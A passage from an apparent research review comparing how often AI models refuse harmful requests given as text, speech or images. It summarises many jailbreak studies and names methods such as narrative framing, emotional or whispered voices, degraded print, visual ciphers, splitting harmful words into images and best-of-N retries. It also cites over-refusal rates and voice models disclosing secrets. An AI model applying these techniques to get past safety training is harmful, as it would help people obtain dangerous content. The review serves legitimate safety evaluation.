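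Human voices gave almost the same result as synthetic ones. Peng and colleagues asked six people, from Chinese, Indian and white American backgrounds, to record all 246 requests. The average success rate was 21.5%, compared with 22.1% for the standard synthetic voice. Three other speech synthesisers produced averages between 21.9% and 22.8%. Synthetic speech seems to be an adequate substitute for human recordings of plain requests read out normally.

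Changing the language had a larger effect. The average was 18.9% for Chinese and between 6.5% and 13.3% for eight other languages. Peng and colleagues suspect that the models had too little training in these languages, so the lower rates may again reflect poor understanding. Qwen2-Audio showed the opposite pattern, answering 7.3% of the requests in English but 25.2% in Korean and 27.2% in Portuguese. This suggests that it was better at understanding those languages than at refusing harmful requests in them.

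### Four levels at which speech attacks work

The comparisons so far mostly use plain requests. An attacker can also change the request or the recording to make refusal less likely. Feng and colleagues at National Taiwan University sort such attacks into four levels by where each one intervenes between the spoken words and the model's reasoning.

| Level | What the attacker changes | Illustration with the paper-crane policy |
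|---|---|---|
| Semantic | What is said | The speaker asks for the folding steps as part of a story |
| Acoustic | How it is said | The speaker asks the same question in a whisper or with another accent |
| Signal | The waveform | The attacker adds noise or echo to the recording |
| Embedding | The internal representation | A harmless-sounding clip produces vectors like those of the question |

At the semantic level, speech works much like text. A transcript would contain the whole attack, so a filter that checks transcripts might catch it. Feng and colleagues divide these attacks into three types. A literal attack is a conventional written jailbreak read aloud, narrative framing gives the model a role in a story, and content dilution surrounds the request with unrelated harmless tasks.

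Acoustic attacks change features of speech such as accent, emotion, apparent age and speaking rate. The transcript may stay the same, so a text-only test would miss any change in the model's behaviour. Feng and colleagues also classify the choice of language as acoustic, although translation changes the words.

Signal attacks edit the recording itself. Some use ordinary operations such as compression or a change of pitch. Others optimise the waveform against a particular model, as an attacker can optimise the pixels of a picture. The edits may also prevent transcription. When Peng and colleagues tried to transcribe their attack recordings for a text filter, some were too distorted.

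Embedding attacks use audio designed to produce particular audio tokens or encoder outputs. An attacker might search for a token sequence that weakens refusal, then synthesise a sound that produces it. The optimised recordings that Geng and colleagues used on Qwen-Audio follow a similar principle. These attacks usually require access to at least the encoder, and Feng and colleagues did not test them in their experiment.

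### Results on ten open models

Feng and colleagues converted 100 harmful requests to speech and sent only the recordings to ten open models, including Qwen3-Omni and two versions of Voxtral. The attack success rates with no added defence were as follows.

| Attack | Tries per request | Average | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct speech | 1 | 7.1% | 0% | 22% |
| Literal attack | 1 | 17.6% | 0% | 74% |
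| Narrative framing | 1 | 37.6% | 5% | 86% |
| Content dilution | 1 | 16.5% | 1% | 45% |
| Varied acoustic delivery | 20 | 45.8% | 12% | 66% |
| Signal changes | 20 | 22.3% | 1% | 62% |

Among single-attempt attacks, narrative framing worked best on average. Qwen3-Omni answered none of the direct requests but 45% of those framed as a story. But on Audio Flamingo 3, narrative framing lowered the success rate from 22% to 5%.

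The two Voxtral models account for nearly all the effect of the literal attack. Without them, its average is 7.0%, compared with 5.8% for direct speech. The average for narrative framing also falls without them, but only to 26.9%.

Varied acoustic delivery has the highest average, but it can't be ranked against the single-try attacks because it is a best-of-N result, which counts a request as successful if any of its 20 recordings works. One of the 20 was the plain request. If each recording had the same independent chance of success, a chance of about 3% would produce the 45.8% average. For the signal changes, about 1.3% would be enough. A typical altered recording could therefore work less often than plain speech and still contribute to a much higher total.

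The name "acoustic" is misleading here too, because only 283 of the 2,000 recordings were in English. The rest were translations into nine other languages, and the translations' success could come from the voice or from weaker safety training in those languages.

Feng and colleagues also found that narrative framing was faster, averaging 12 seconds per request compared with 75 seconds for the 20 acoustic versions, including the time to prepare the audio and judge the answers. An attacker who wants a quick answer may therefore prefer narrative framing, while a tester looking for rare failures has more reason to try many voices.

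A model can also have a low attack success rate because it refuses too many requests, including harmless ones. MOSS-Audio-4B answered only 1% of the direct harmful requests, but it refused 56% of the harmless ones. Voxtral-Small, the model most vulnerable to narrative framing, refused 1% of the harmless requests. Recognizing a harmless request can require more than its words. *AOR-Bench* (2026) includes requests that sound harmful unless the listener considers the background audio.

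Feng and colleagues did not type the same attacks to the same models, so their results cannot show whether speech made refusal less likely.

### Written jailbreaks read aloud

JALMBench does allow that comparison for four written jailbreak methods. Peng and colleagues tested each as text and as speech on all 12 models.

| Method | Typed | Spoken |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive rewording, any of 40 versions | 86.3% | 90.4% |
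| Examples of harmful answers placed first, any of three versions | 15.6% | 42.3% |
| A story within a story | 36.8% | 21.8% |
| A role-play template | 33.2% | 22.8% |

Speech raised the success rate of two jailbreak methods and lowered it for the other two. A jailbreak that works in writing may depend on details of wording or layout that the model handles differently in speech. The averages again include models that are bad at interpreting long recordings, so a lower success rate for spoken jailbreaks doesn't necessarily mean the models are better at refusing them.

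Peng and colleagues also tested four attacks designed for audio. One, which moves a sensitive word from the typed message into a recording, succeeded 45.4% of the time. Trying 18 edited recordings per request succeeded 54.2% of the time, and trying 600 raised this to 88.9%. On GPT-4o-Audio, the success rate was only 5.7% with 18 recordings but 65.4% with 600.

The fourth attack, AdvWave, reached 96.2%. In the version behind this figure, another language model rewrote the request for up to 30 rounds and a synthesiser read out each attempt. The figure therefore mostly measures persistent rewriting, although Peng and colleagues cite it as evidence that models are vulnerable to direct manipulation of sound. A different version of AdvWave, which does alter the sound but needs access to the model's internals, averaged 81.2% on three open models.

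### Same words, different delivery

To measure the effect of the voice, a tester has to keep the words fixed. *Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs* (Qian and Li, 2026) tested the same 95 harmful requests in six styles of synthetic speech. Qwen2-Audio answered 4 of the requests when they were typed and 4 when a neutral voice read them out. With a panicked voice it answered 38, with an angry voice 35, with fast speech 32 and with a whisper 28.

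These are single tries, so the increase does not depend on best-of-N. At least one of the six styles worked for 44 requests, only six more than panic alone. Five styles shared one synthetic speaker. The sixth, a commanding voice, used a different one, and leaving it out lowers the total from 44 to 40.

Emotional wording mattered much less than emotional delivery. When the text contained urgent or angry phrases but the voice stayed flat, the model answered 11 requests. With both emotional wording and emotional delivery, it answered 48, which is not clearly more than the 44 it answered with emotional delivery alone.

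Qian and Li suggest that safety training may include little emotional speech, or that a model may treat a distressed voice as an emergency and try to help. Requests about self-harm succeeded most often (10 of 15), which fits the second explanation. Qian and Li set all the recordings to the same loudness, but a single style could still change several other features, such as pitch and speaking rate, so the experiment does not show which feature mattered. Differences in how accurately the model recognized the words could also have contributed, even though Qian and Li removed recordings with clear transcription errors.

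The effect was smaller on GPT-4o. At least one of the six styles succeeded for 15 of the 95 requests (about 16%), compared with about 2% for a single neutral recording. In a small test on Qwen2-Audio, three people each read 20 requests in a panicked voice, and 25 of the 60 recordings succeeded.

Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak-AudioBench*, reached a different result for the same model, Qwen2-Audio. They converted 4,700 questions to speech and made 20 edited versions of each, changing features such as volume, pitch, accent, emotion and background noise. On the more openly harmful questions, the jailbreak success rate was 16.8% with the original recordings. Versions with laughter or screaming lowered it by about 4 percentage points, and most other edits also reduced it.

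The two studies used different requests, judges and methods of producing emotional speech, so it is hard to tell which difference matters. Qian and Li withheld their recordings because of the risk of misuse, which makes the disagreement harder to resolve. The large effect of panic they found is best treated as specific to those recordings until someone reproduces it.

The same edit could have opposite effects on the other models Cheng and colleagues tested. Exaggerated intonation lowered the attack success rate on the smaller SALMONN model by 25 to 28 points, while its strongest form raised the rate on the larger one by almost 12. Machine noise raised both rates, by 20 and 29 points. The original rate for GPT-4o-Audio was below 1%, and no edit raised it by more than 1.7 points.

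Cheng and colleagues compared internal vectors from three of the models to see why models reacted so differently. In all three, the encoder first grouped recordings by type of edit. In later layers of Qwen2-Audio, the edited recordings moved close to the originals, so these layers mostly represented what the speaker said. In the smaller SALMONN model, recordings with different edits stayed apart through the final layer. A model may therefore refuse more consistently if it learns to ignore irrelevant changes in the sound, although three models are too few to establish this.

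Cheng and colleagues also combined edits to make 32 versions of each of 262 requests, and counted a request as successful if any version worked. By this measure, Qwen2-Audio's success rate rose from 13.3% to 48.8%, although most single edits had made it less likely to answer. The rate rose from 31.6% to 85.1% for the smaller SALMONN model and from 0.7% to 8.4% for GPT-4o-Audio.

### Stories told in a persuasive voice

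In January 2026, Yu and colleagues reported that harmful requests hidden in spoken narratives had a 98.26% success rate on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which they describe as substantially higher than text-only baselines. However, they tested a different attack in typed form, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of speech.

Their typed attack places the request inside several layers of fiction. Under the paper-crane policy, a character in a story might tell a second story in which someone teaches origami. Yu and colleagues read the same text aloud in a plain voice and in five styles meant to sound, for example, authoritative or friendly. The second attack was AdvWave, with up to 30 rounds of rewriting. These are the results for Gemini 2.0 Flash on a standard set of 520 requests:

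| Attack | How it reached the model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Layered fiction | Typed | 86.2% |
| Layered fiction | Plain speech | 84.0% or 88.0% |
| Layered fiction | Best of five speaking styles | 88.7% |
| Repeated rewriting | Plain speech | 89.6% |
| Repeated rewriting | Speaking style chosen in each round | 98.3% |

Yu and colleagues give two figures for plain speech in different parts of the paper, one below the typed rate and one above it. The best speaking style beat typing by only 2.5 points, and they chose it after seeing the results for all five. With repeated rewriting, choosing a speaking style added 8.7 points, so most of the 98.26% success rate was possible without a persuasive voice. They report no typed version of that attack.

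Speech made a larger difference on GPT-4o's real-time voice version. The layered story succeeded 44.4% of the time when typed, about 48% in a plain voice and 57.9% in the most effective speaking style. In another test, with human speakers, 20 stories succeeded 50% of the time as text, 45% in an ordinary voice and 55% in an authoritative one. Each voice result differs from the text result by only one story, so this test adds little evidence.

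Speaking style had almost no effect on requests without a story. An urgent voice raised the success rate from 1.0% to 1.6% on GPT-4o and from 4.3% to 5.6% on Gemini 2.0 Flash. Qian and Li found a much larger effect on the same Gemini model, with a success rate of 21.2% compared with at most 3.4% for plain text or neutral speech, but they counted a request as successful if any of six styles worked.

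Gemini 2.0 Flash's near-total failure under this attack is weak evidence of how the Gemini 3 models respond to speech. Google announced Gemini 2.0 in December 2024, more than a year before Yu and colleagues published their results, and in July 2026 Qian and Li listed Gemini 2.0 Flash as a historical comparison.

### Newer voice models

In VoxSafeBench, a more recent matched test, Wang and colleagues gave harmful requests to Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3-Omni and other models as text, as clean synthetic speech, and as speech with varied speakers and background noise. The open models refused more than 91% of the plain requests, and moving from text to speech made little difference. Gemini 3 Pro refused 82.5% of typed English requests and 92.1% of clean recordings. GPT-4o-Audio also refused more than 91% of the spoken requests, but it was not tested on typed ones.

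Jailbreaks greatly reduced refusals of both typed and spoken requests, but the drop was larger for typed ones. When a conversation built up to the harmful request over several turns, most models refused fewer than 15% of the typed versions. Wang and colleagues observed that models tended to give long, detailed harmful answers to text but more often gave short refusals to speech. They attribute this to a stronger tendency to be helpful in text. This is the opposite of what we would expect if speech generally bypassed text-based safeguards.

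Protection of private data carried over less well from text to speech. Wang and colleagues asked models to repeat, format or save secrets such as account numbers and access keys. Gemini 3 Pro disclosed the secret in 23.9% of typed cases and 77.7% of clean spoken ones. For Gemini 3 Flash, the rates were 68.5% and 89.8%. The open models disclosed slightly less in speech than in text.

Mishearing can't explain the Gemini results. When asked directly, Gemini 3 Flash recognised 98.0% of the clean English recordings as containing sensitive data, yet it disclosed the secret in 88.8% of them. A model can therefore refuse dangerous instructions equally well in speech and text but break another of its safety rules much more often in speech.

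Newer developer reports give high safety scores for speech but don't compare them with scores for typed requests. *NemotronLabs VoiceChat* (2026) reports that a model trained on spoken safety examples refused all 520 direct harmful requests in a standard synthetic speech test. This shows that training on speech can make a model reliably refuse plain requests. The test did not include the stories, emotional voices or repeated attempts that succeeded on other models.

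*Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime* (2026) compares several commercial voice systems. On 939 English prompts that a model should not answer, OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2 scored 88.6%, the previous Qwen version scored 91.8%, and the new Qwen model scored higher than both. But in longer conversations with repeated questions and deliberate pressure, GPT-Realtime-2 behaved safely in 96% of sessions and the new Qwen model in 92%.

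## Is a request shown in an image refused less often than a typed one?

Several recent models refuse a plain English request printed clearly in an image about as often as they refuse the typed version. The gap is larger when the request is in some less widely spoken languages, when the print is hard to read, or when a photograph supplies part of the meaning. Some requests succeed more often when typed than when shown in an image.

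The answer also depends on what researchers count as the same request. Printing the typed words in an image keeps the wording the same, but rewriting a photograph and a question as one sentence, or turning a visual puzzle into a written one, changes it.

### The same words, typed and printed

In *MUSE*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful requests from two standard sets, each as typed text and as an image of that text. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 93% of the typed requests and 96% of the images, and Gemini 3 Flash refused 92% and 96%. Only the older GPT-4o refused the images much less often, at 71% compared with 96% for typed requests.

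A content filter may have stopped some of the requests that GPT-4o did not refuse, so even that gap does not mean that the model answered an extra quarter of them. The researchers counted non-responses separately from refusals, and treated an empty reply as a non-response if the provider's content filter seemed to have caused it.

Wang, Lin and colleagues also ran two multi-turn attacks. In one version they sent every turn as text, and in the other they switched between text, images and any other form the model accepted. Across 24 comparisons, switching never clearly increased the success rate. On GPT-4o, which received only text and images, switching lowered one attack's success rate from 27% to 16%.

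The choice of language can matter much more. In *Beyond Words*, Derner and Batistič (2025) machine-translated a set of harmful English requests into six other languages. They gave three samples of 140 requests to three models, both as typed text and as an image of a single line of black text on white. The table shows the refusal rate for typed requests minus the rate for image requests, in percentage points, averaged over the samples. A positive number means the model refused fewer image requests.

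| Language | GPT-4.1-mini | Llama 4 Scout | Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 6 | −10 | 1 |
| Spanish | 11 | 6 | 2 |
| French | 12 | 6 | 5 |
| German | 18 | −3 | 4 |
| Czech | 14 | 19 | 24 |
| Slovenian | 25 | 20 | 23 |
| Valencian | 32 | 8 | 12 |

The gap averages about 20 points for Czech, Slovenian and Valencian, and about 5 for the other four languages. In English, Llama 4 Scout refused more of the printed requests, and its share of harmful answers fell from 11% to 4%.

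The largest gap appeared when GPT-4.1-mini received Valencian requests as printed text in images. Its refusal rate fell by 32 points, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 1% to 32%. Poor reading can't explain this gap, because the model evidently read the requests well enough to answer them.

There are other reasons for caution. Derner and Batistič only spot-checked the translations, and a single model judged whether each reply was harmful "or inappropriate", which is a looser test than whether the reply gave the forbidden information. The printed requests also came with no typed instruction. When the researchers added a system prompt telling GPT-4.1-mini to ignore its safeguards, the model refused more of the printed requests in all seven languages. Derner and Batistič suggest the prompt may have triggered the model's safety training.

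### Print that is hard to read

The tests so far used clean print. Song, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Hard to Read, Easy to Jailbreak*, varied its quality. They put 770 harmful requests into a role-play framing and gave them to ten models as text and as images at a range of resolutions. All ten models gave more harmful answers to the images, at least at the resolution where each model did worst. These are five of the results:

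| Model | Typed | Printed, at the model's worst resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 42.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 12.7% | 32.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.5% | 57.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B Thinking | 36.7% | 86.2% |
| Intern-S1 | 90.8% | 95.0% |

At the lowest resolutions, the models could not read the requests and gave almost no harmful answers. The attack success rate peaked at middle resolutions, where the models could transcribe between 69% and 99% of the words. At higher resolutions, it fell back to about the same level as for typed requests.

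Song and colleagues picked the worst resolution for each model after seeing the results, so the right-hand column overstates the risk from an ordinary photograph of a page. But that selection alone is unlikely to explain a rise from zero to 43%. The gap also persisted for requests in Chinese. A system that shrinks pages to save computing power may normally operate in the middle range of resolutions.

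### Written jailbreaks lose force in print

Three Cisco researchers found the opposite. In *Reading Between the Pixels*, Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026) sent 1,000 adversarial prompts to four models, both as typed text and as images of the text in twelve font sizes. For the images, the table gives the best result among the twelve sizes.

| Model | Typed | Printed, at the most successful size |
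|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.6% | 7.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.6% | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 85.0% | 75.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 48.9% | 48.2% |

Choosing the best of twelve sizes should favour print, yet typed prompts did better on all four models, though only barely on Qwen3-VL.

All the prompts were existing text jailbreaks, which gave the typed versions an advantage. About 23% contained strings that a computer had optimised as text. These strings depend on how a model splits text into tokens, and an image of them reaches the model in a different form. On GPT-4o, these prompts succeeded 76.4% of the time when typed and 4.9% when shown in an image.

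They explain only part of the difference. Without them, the success rates are about 23% for typed prompts and 8% for printed ones on GPT-4o, and 43% and 20% on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The remaining prompts relied on persuasion, role play and similar methods, which also seem to work less well when printed on these two models.

The two studies also disagree about blurred text. Song and colleagues found that blur sharply raised the success rate on Doubao and Qwen3-VL. Balakrishnan and colleagues found that moderate blur lowered the rate on Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 18.0% to 14.9%, and heavy blur lowered it to 0.7%. Heavy blur may have made the words unreadable, as the lowest resolutions did in Song and colleagues' study, but the result for moderate blur is harder to reconcile. The prompts probably matter too. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 0% of the typed prompts in one study and 46.6% in the other, so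 the rate could only rise in the first study but could fall a long way in the second.

### Photographs that supply the missing words

People who want advice about an object usually photograph it and ask about "this", rather than print their question. *MSTS* (Röttger, Attanasio and colleagues, 2025) contains 400 test prompts of this kind, covering 40 types of hazard. Each pairs a short text with a photograph, and the danger is clear only from the two together. The prompts imitate an ordinary user who asks for advice or announces a plan, not a skilled attacker.

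The researchers also wrote a text-only version of every prompt. Under the imaginary paper-crane policy, a photograph of a paper crane with the question "Should I fold this?" would become "Should I fold a paper crane?" They tested ten models on the prompts with photographs but only two on the text-only versions, because people had to label all the replies.

| Reply | MiniCPM-2.6, photograph | MiniCPM-2.6, text | GPT-4o, photograph | GPT-4o, text |
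|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 7.3% | 2.5% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Safe by accident | 9.0% | 2.3% | 5.5% | 0.5% |
| Safe by design | 83.7% | 95.2% | 93.4% | 98.5% |

MiniCPM-2.6, an open model, gave unsafe replies to 29 of the prompts with photographs and 10 of the written ones. GPT-4o gave four unsafe replies to each kind. A reply counted as unsafe only if it encouraged the dangerous action or helped with it. Two annotators agreed in more than 97% of cases.

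#### Safe by accident

Röttger and colleagues call a reply safe by design if it shows that the model recognised the danger. The model might refuse, tell the user not to go ahead, or list the safety issues. They call a reply safe by accident if it is harmless but doesn't show that the model recognised the danger. The model might misread the picture, only describe it, say it doesn't know, or ask what the user means.

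The distinction can change how two models compare. MiniCPM-2.6 and Qwen2-VL each gave unsafe replies to 7.3% of the prompts with photographs, but 53.0% of Qwen2-VL's replies were safe only by accident, compared with 9.0% of MiniCPM's. Excluding those replies, the unsafe rate is about 16% for Qwen2-VL and 8% for MiniCPM. A version of Qwen2-VL with better vision and the same safety training could be more dangerous.

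MiniCPM's gap remains after the same correction. Among replies that were not safe by accident, 8.0% were unsafe with photographs and 2.6% with text. *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025) builds this correction into its scores by counting harmful answers and refusals only when the model understood the input. This can skew comparisons between forms of input, because a model may understand different requests in each form, and the ones it understands as pictures may be easier or more obviously dangerous.

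The comparison in *MSTS* is careful but narrow. It covers two models from 2024, with one reply to each prompt, and the researchers chose MiniCPM-2.6 partly because it was among the least safe. The written prompts also name the object in the photograph, which the model must otherwise recognise for itself. The gap for MiniCPM therefore combines any weakness in its refusals with the difficulty of recognising what the picture shows. *CSR-Bench* (2026) has a similar limitation, since it uses Gemini to combine each picture and question into one sentence.

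#### Moving only the harmful words

Another approach keeps most of the request in the typed message. In *Text2VLM*, Downer, Craven and colleagues (2025) used a program that moves the harmful words into a numbered list in an image and replaces them in the text with references to the list. They tested four older open models from the LLaVA and VILA families, and all four refused less often when part of the request was in an image.

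Downer and colleagues also tested harmless questions as a control, and the models understood nearly all of these when typed but noticeably fewer after the conversion. Refusals still fell when the researchers counted only requests that the models had understood, most clearly for medical requests. The models already refused few typed requests about cyberattacks and hate speech, so there was little room for a drop.

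In 20 of the 80 examples that people checked, the conversion program had left at least one harmful term in the typed text. The program also shortened requests of more than 200 characters, so some comparisons changed the wording of the request as well as its form.

### Visual puzzles and written puzzles

Azulay and colleagues make the broadest claim for a difference between pictures and text. They argue that their attacks reveal a "cross-modality alignment gap", meaning that safety training on text does not automatically carry over to the same intent shown visually. They started from 159 harmful requests and paired each visual attack with a written version of the same trick. Each cell in the table gives the success rate for the visual version first, then the rate for the written one, with up to five tries per request in most cases.

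| Attack | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-VL-32B | Qwen3-VL-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cipher | 40.9 / 10.7 | 8.2 / 5.7 | 97.5 / 89.3 | 14.5 / 15.1 | 87.4 / 84.9 | 86.2 / 86.8 |
| Object replaced in a scene | 4.1 / 8.1 | 11.5 / 16.9 | 52.0 / 58.8 | 45.6 / 19.0 | 41.1 / 39.0 | 35.6 / 29.5 |
| Words replaced on a cover or sign | 12.9 / 8.1 | 14.4 / 16.9 | 32.8 / 58.8 | 48.6 / 19.0 | 58.1 / 39.0 | 51.5 / 29.5 |
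| Analogy riddle | 13.8 / 39.6 | 13.2 / 24.5 | 52.2 / 67.9 | 6.3 / not tested | 38.4 / 62.3 | 29.6 / 51.6 |

These results do not show a general gap between typed and visual requests. The visual version did better in 11 of the 23 comparisons and worse in the other 12, and the average difference favours pictures by only 0.4 points. Written riddles did better than visual ones on all five models that received both.

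Some individual differences are large. In the main example Azulay and colleagues give, the cipher did 30 points better as a picture than as text on Claude Haiku 4.5. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, both kinds of replacement did more than 25 points better as pictures. But on Gemini 3 Flash, replacing words on a cover or sign did 26 points worse than the written version. A developer can't infer from one of these attacks how a model will respond to another.

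The differences also vary by subject. On cybercrime, the visual cipher succeeded against Haiku 72.7% of the time and the written one 6.1%. On misinformation, each succeeded 33.3% of the time. GPT-5.2's increase from 5.7% to 8.2% comes from four requests, three of them about misinformation.

#### Fewer refusals, but not always more answers

So far these figures count harmful answers. Azulay and colleagues also report how often the models refused, and the two measures can point in opposite directions. For Claude Haiku 4.5, these are the shares of all tries:

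| Version | Refused | Misunderstood | Fully answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written cipher | 95.2% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| Visual cipher | 45.8% | 37.2% | 13.5% |
| Written riddle | 37.9% | 37.1% | 22.2% |
| Visual riddle | 25.8% | 67.8% | 5.4% |

Haiku refused the visual cipher 49 percentage points less often than the written one, but fully answered it only about 10 points more often. Most of the drop in refusals came from Haiku misunderstanding the request instead. Haiku also refused visual riddles less often than written ones, but it answered them less often too, so the visual version would look more dangerous to a tester who counted only refusals and less dangerous to one who counted only harmful answers.

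#### Are the written versions equivalent?

The two ciphers are the closest match. They encode the same words with the same number of decoys and similar instructions, but one uses symbols and the other uses invented words. The written key also puts the words of the request into the typed message, where a model trained on text may be more likely to notice them. That is part of what the comparison is meant to measure. The difference in how often models misunderstood the two ciphers suggests that the visual version is also harder to decode.

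The written and visual versions of the replacement attacks are less closely matched. Both visual attacks are compared with the same written one, which uses sentences where a harmless word stands in for the harmful one. The visual attacks give the model different clues, one through a scene with a missing object and the other through an altered book cover. The scoring may also differ, because partial answers count as successes in an appendix on the altered covers and signs, while only full answers count in the main text. If the researchers used the looser rule for the covers and signs, the visual figures in that row are too high by comparison.

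An image generator drew the pictures for the riddles from written descriptions, which made the clues more ambiguous. By the researchers' count, misunderstanding rose by 14 to 35 points on the four models for which they give figures. The written riddles may therefore have worked better because their clues were clearer, not because models were less likely to refuse them.

None of the comparisons includes the original request typed plainly, so they show whether a trick works better in an image or in text, but not how much either version helps an attacker compared with asking directly.

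### Older attacks on newer models

Azulay and colleagues also ran five earlier visual attacks on the same six models. These had no written counterparts, so they do not measure a gap, but they show how much has changed since 2023 and 2024. These are the success rates with up to five tries, in percent:

| Attack | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-VL-32B | Qwen3-VL-235B |
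|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FigStep | 45.9 | 3.8 | 10.1 | 10.1 | 11.3 | 49.1 |
| MM-SafetyBench, print | 5.0 | 5.7 | 11.9 | 5.0 | 37.7 | 33.3 |
| MM-SafetyBench, scene | 6.3 | 10.8 | 22.2 | 7.6 | 56.3 | 48.7 |
| MM-SafetyBench, both | 11.5 | 6.1 | 20.3 | 6.8 | 60.8 | 44.6 |
| HADES | 9.0 | 2.0 | 12.0 | 13.1 | 32.0 | 11.0 |

FigStep succeeds about 22% of the time on average here, compared with 82.5% on the six open models in its original test, although the two tests used different requests and judges. On Claude Haiku 4.5, however, it still succeeded more often than any of the four new visual attacks.

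In the MM-SafetyBench attacks, images of harmful scenes now succeed more often than images of printed requests on all six models. On LLaVA-1.5, the printed requests succeeded more often. Developers may have done more to protect their models against printed requests than against harmful scenes. Improvements in the models' vision could also have made the scenes more useful to an attacker.

### A security company's test

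Some of the most alarming figures come from Enkrypt AI, which sells AI security. Its paper *Beyond Text* (Kumar, Jena and colleagues, October 2025) reported that models with almost perfect safety on typed requests failed more than 75% of the time on altered images or sound. The paper's 1,900 prompts are 190 requests in ten forms each.

The highest success rate for images was 89%, which researchers reached by sending Meta's Llama 4 models 100 requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, with the key words split across several pictures. On the same subjects, the highest success rates against GPT-4o and GLM-4.5V were between 17% and 24%. The typed versions rarely succeeded.

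The difference for Llama 4 is too large to dismiss, but showing the request in an image doesn't account for all of it, because the FigStep attacks also reword the request. Kumar and colleagues also left out types of sample that had little effect on the models they tested, which tends to raise the reported rates. For speech, they compare 0% for typed requests with 74% for recordings with an added echo, but the typed figure comes from GPT-4o and the spoken one from a separate model, GPT-4o-Audio.

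A company that sells protection has a commercial reason to emphasise weaknesses, and these design choices all make a large gap more likely. The results are better evidence that some models had serious weaknesses in 2025 than they are of how much pictures or speech reduce refusal in general.

### When the gap appears, vanishes or reverses

The best current estimate is that models that read text in images well refuse plain English requests in clear print about as often as typed ones, with a few exceptions such as GPT-4o. Models refuse the image version less often when the request is in a language such as Slovenian or Valencian, or when the print is poor but still legible, even though they understand enough to answer.

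Models probably refuse harmful photographs less often than images of harmful text. Across ten models, *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) reports refusal rates of 61% to 100% for printed harmful text and 10% to 93% for harmful photographs, each paired with a neutral typed question. However, the evidence from photographs and sentences with matched content comes from only a few older models, and GPT-4o gave no more unsafe replies to the photographs than to the text.

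The gap reverses most clearly when the typed version is already an effective jailbreak, or when showing a puzzle as a picture makes it harder for the model to solve. The second reversal may not last as models get better at interpreting pictures.

The typed baseline can also mislead because it usually includes no image, and on LLaVA-1.5 adding even a blank image doubled the attack success rate. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests for this effect by sending the same typed request with and without a blank image.

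## Why does refusal learned from text carry over only partly?

A model that answers a forbidden question about a photograph may have no mechanism for refusing requests that involve images, or it may have one that the photograph doesn't trigger. Developers would have to build a missing mechanism, probably with many forbidden images, but may only need to correct an existing one. Researchers have investigated this by changing the internal vectors of open models and checking whether the models refuse more or less often. Most of their results suggest that the mechanism exists but responds more strongly to text than to images. The mere presence of an image can also make a model more or less likely to refuse.

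### Learning to see can weaken refusal

Some of the loss occurs even when the request contains no image. *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (Zong, Bohdal and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with the vision-language models built from them, using text-only requests. On a standard test, the language model Vicuna answered 9.5% of harmful questions, while LLaVA-1.5, made by training Vicuna on images, answered 26.5%. LLaVA-1.5 also answered more of the harmless questions that sound risky, 91.2% compared with Vicuna's 74.0%.

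Unsafe training data was part of the cause. A classifier flagged 247 examples in LLaVA's training data as unsafe. Zong and colleagues removed them and retrained the model, but the new version, called Clean LLaVA, still answered 22.5% of the harmful questions, more than twice Vicuna's share. The classifier may have missed some unsafe examples, but the result suggests that even ordinary training on images can weaken refusals. For another version, called Mixed LLaVA, the researchers added about 3,000 safety examples with pictures to the training data.

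### Harmful words count for more than harmful scenes

*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* examines which part of a message a model's refusal depends on. Jiaxuan Li and colleagues combined each of 472 harmful requests with eight image conditions and three kinds of typed question, which gave about 11,300 messages for each of ten open models. The image conditions were no image, a blank image, random noise, a harmless photograph, a picture of the harmful subject, and the request itself printed in each of three styles.

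The typed prompt was either the harmful request, an unrelated harmless question, or a neutral instruction to list the steps of the activity shown. Under the paper-crane policy, a user might send a picture of a paper crane and ask how to fold one, what the capital of Peru is, or how to do what the picture shows.

These are the refusal rates for five of the image conditions, averaged over the ten models:

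| Image | Harmful request typed | Unrelated harmless question | Neutral question about the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.6% | 2.6% | not listed |
| Blank | 92.5% | 4.6% | not listed |
| Harmless photograph | 95.0% | 13.9% | not listed |
| Harmful picture | 90.9% | 18.0% | 65.3% |
| Printed request | 89.4% | 29.2% | 87.5% |

When the user typed the harmful request, the image made little difference on average, with two exceptions. Qwen2.5-VL's refusal rate fell from 90.7% with no image to 76.9% with a harmful picture. Qwen3-VL-2B's rose from 85.6% with no image to at least 88% with any image.

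Adding a harmful picture to an unrelated harmless question raised the refusal rate from 2.6% to 18.0%. But adding a harmless photograph raised it to 13.9%, so most of the increase was not due to harmful content. A printed request had a larger effect, even though the user had not asked the model to act on it.

The neutral question best tests the picture's influence because the typed words don't reveal the harmful subject. With this question, the models refused printed requests much more often than harmful pictures. The difference was largest for GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, which refused 61.7% of the printed requests and 10.4% of the pictures. Jiaxuan Li and colleagues conclude that harmful words, including words the model reads off a picture, trigger refusal more than harmful scenes do. However, part of the difference could arise because a printed request states exactly what the user wants, while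 a picture of the same subject may suggest several activities, some of them innocent.

### Silencing the neurons behind refusal

The researchers then looked for individual neurons that cause refusal. A neuron here is one of the numbers that a layer of the network computes, and the search covered about a million of them in each model. The method is called ablation, which means disabling part of a system to learn what it does:

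1. Give the model harmful and harmless requests. Keep the harmful ones it refuses and the harmless ones it answers.
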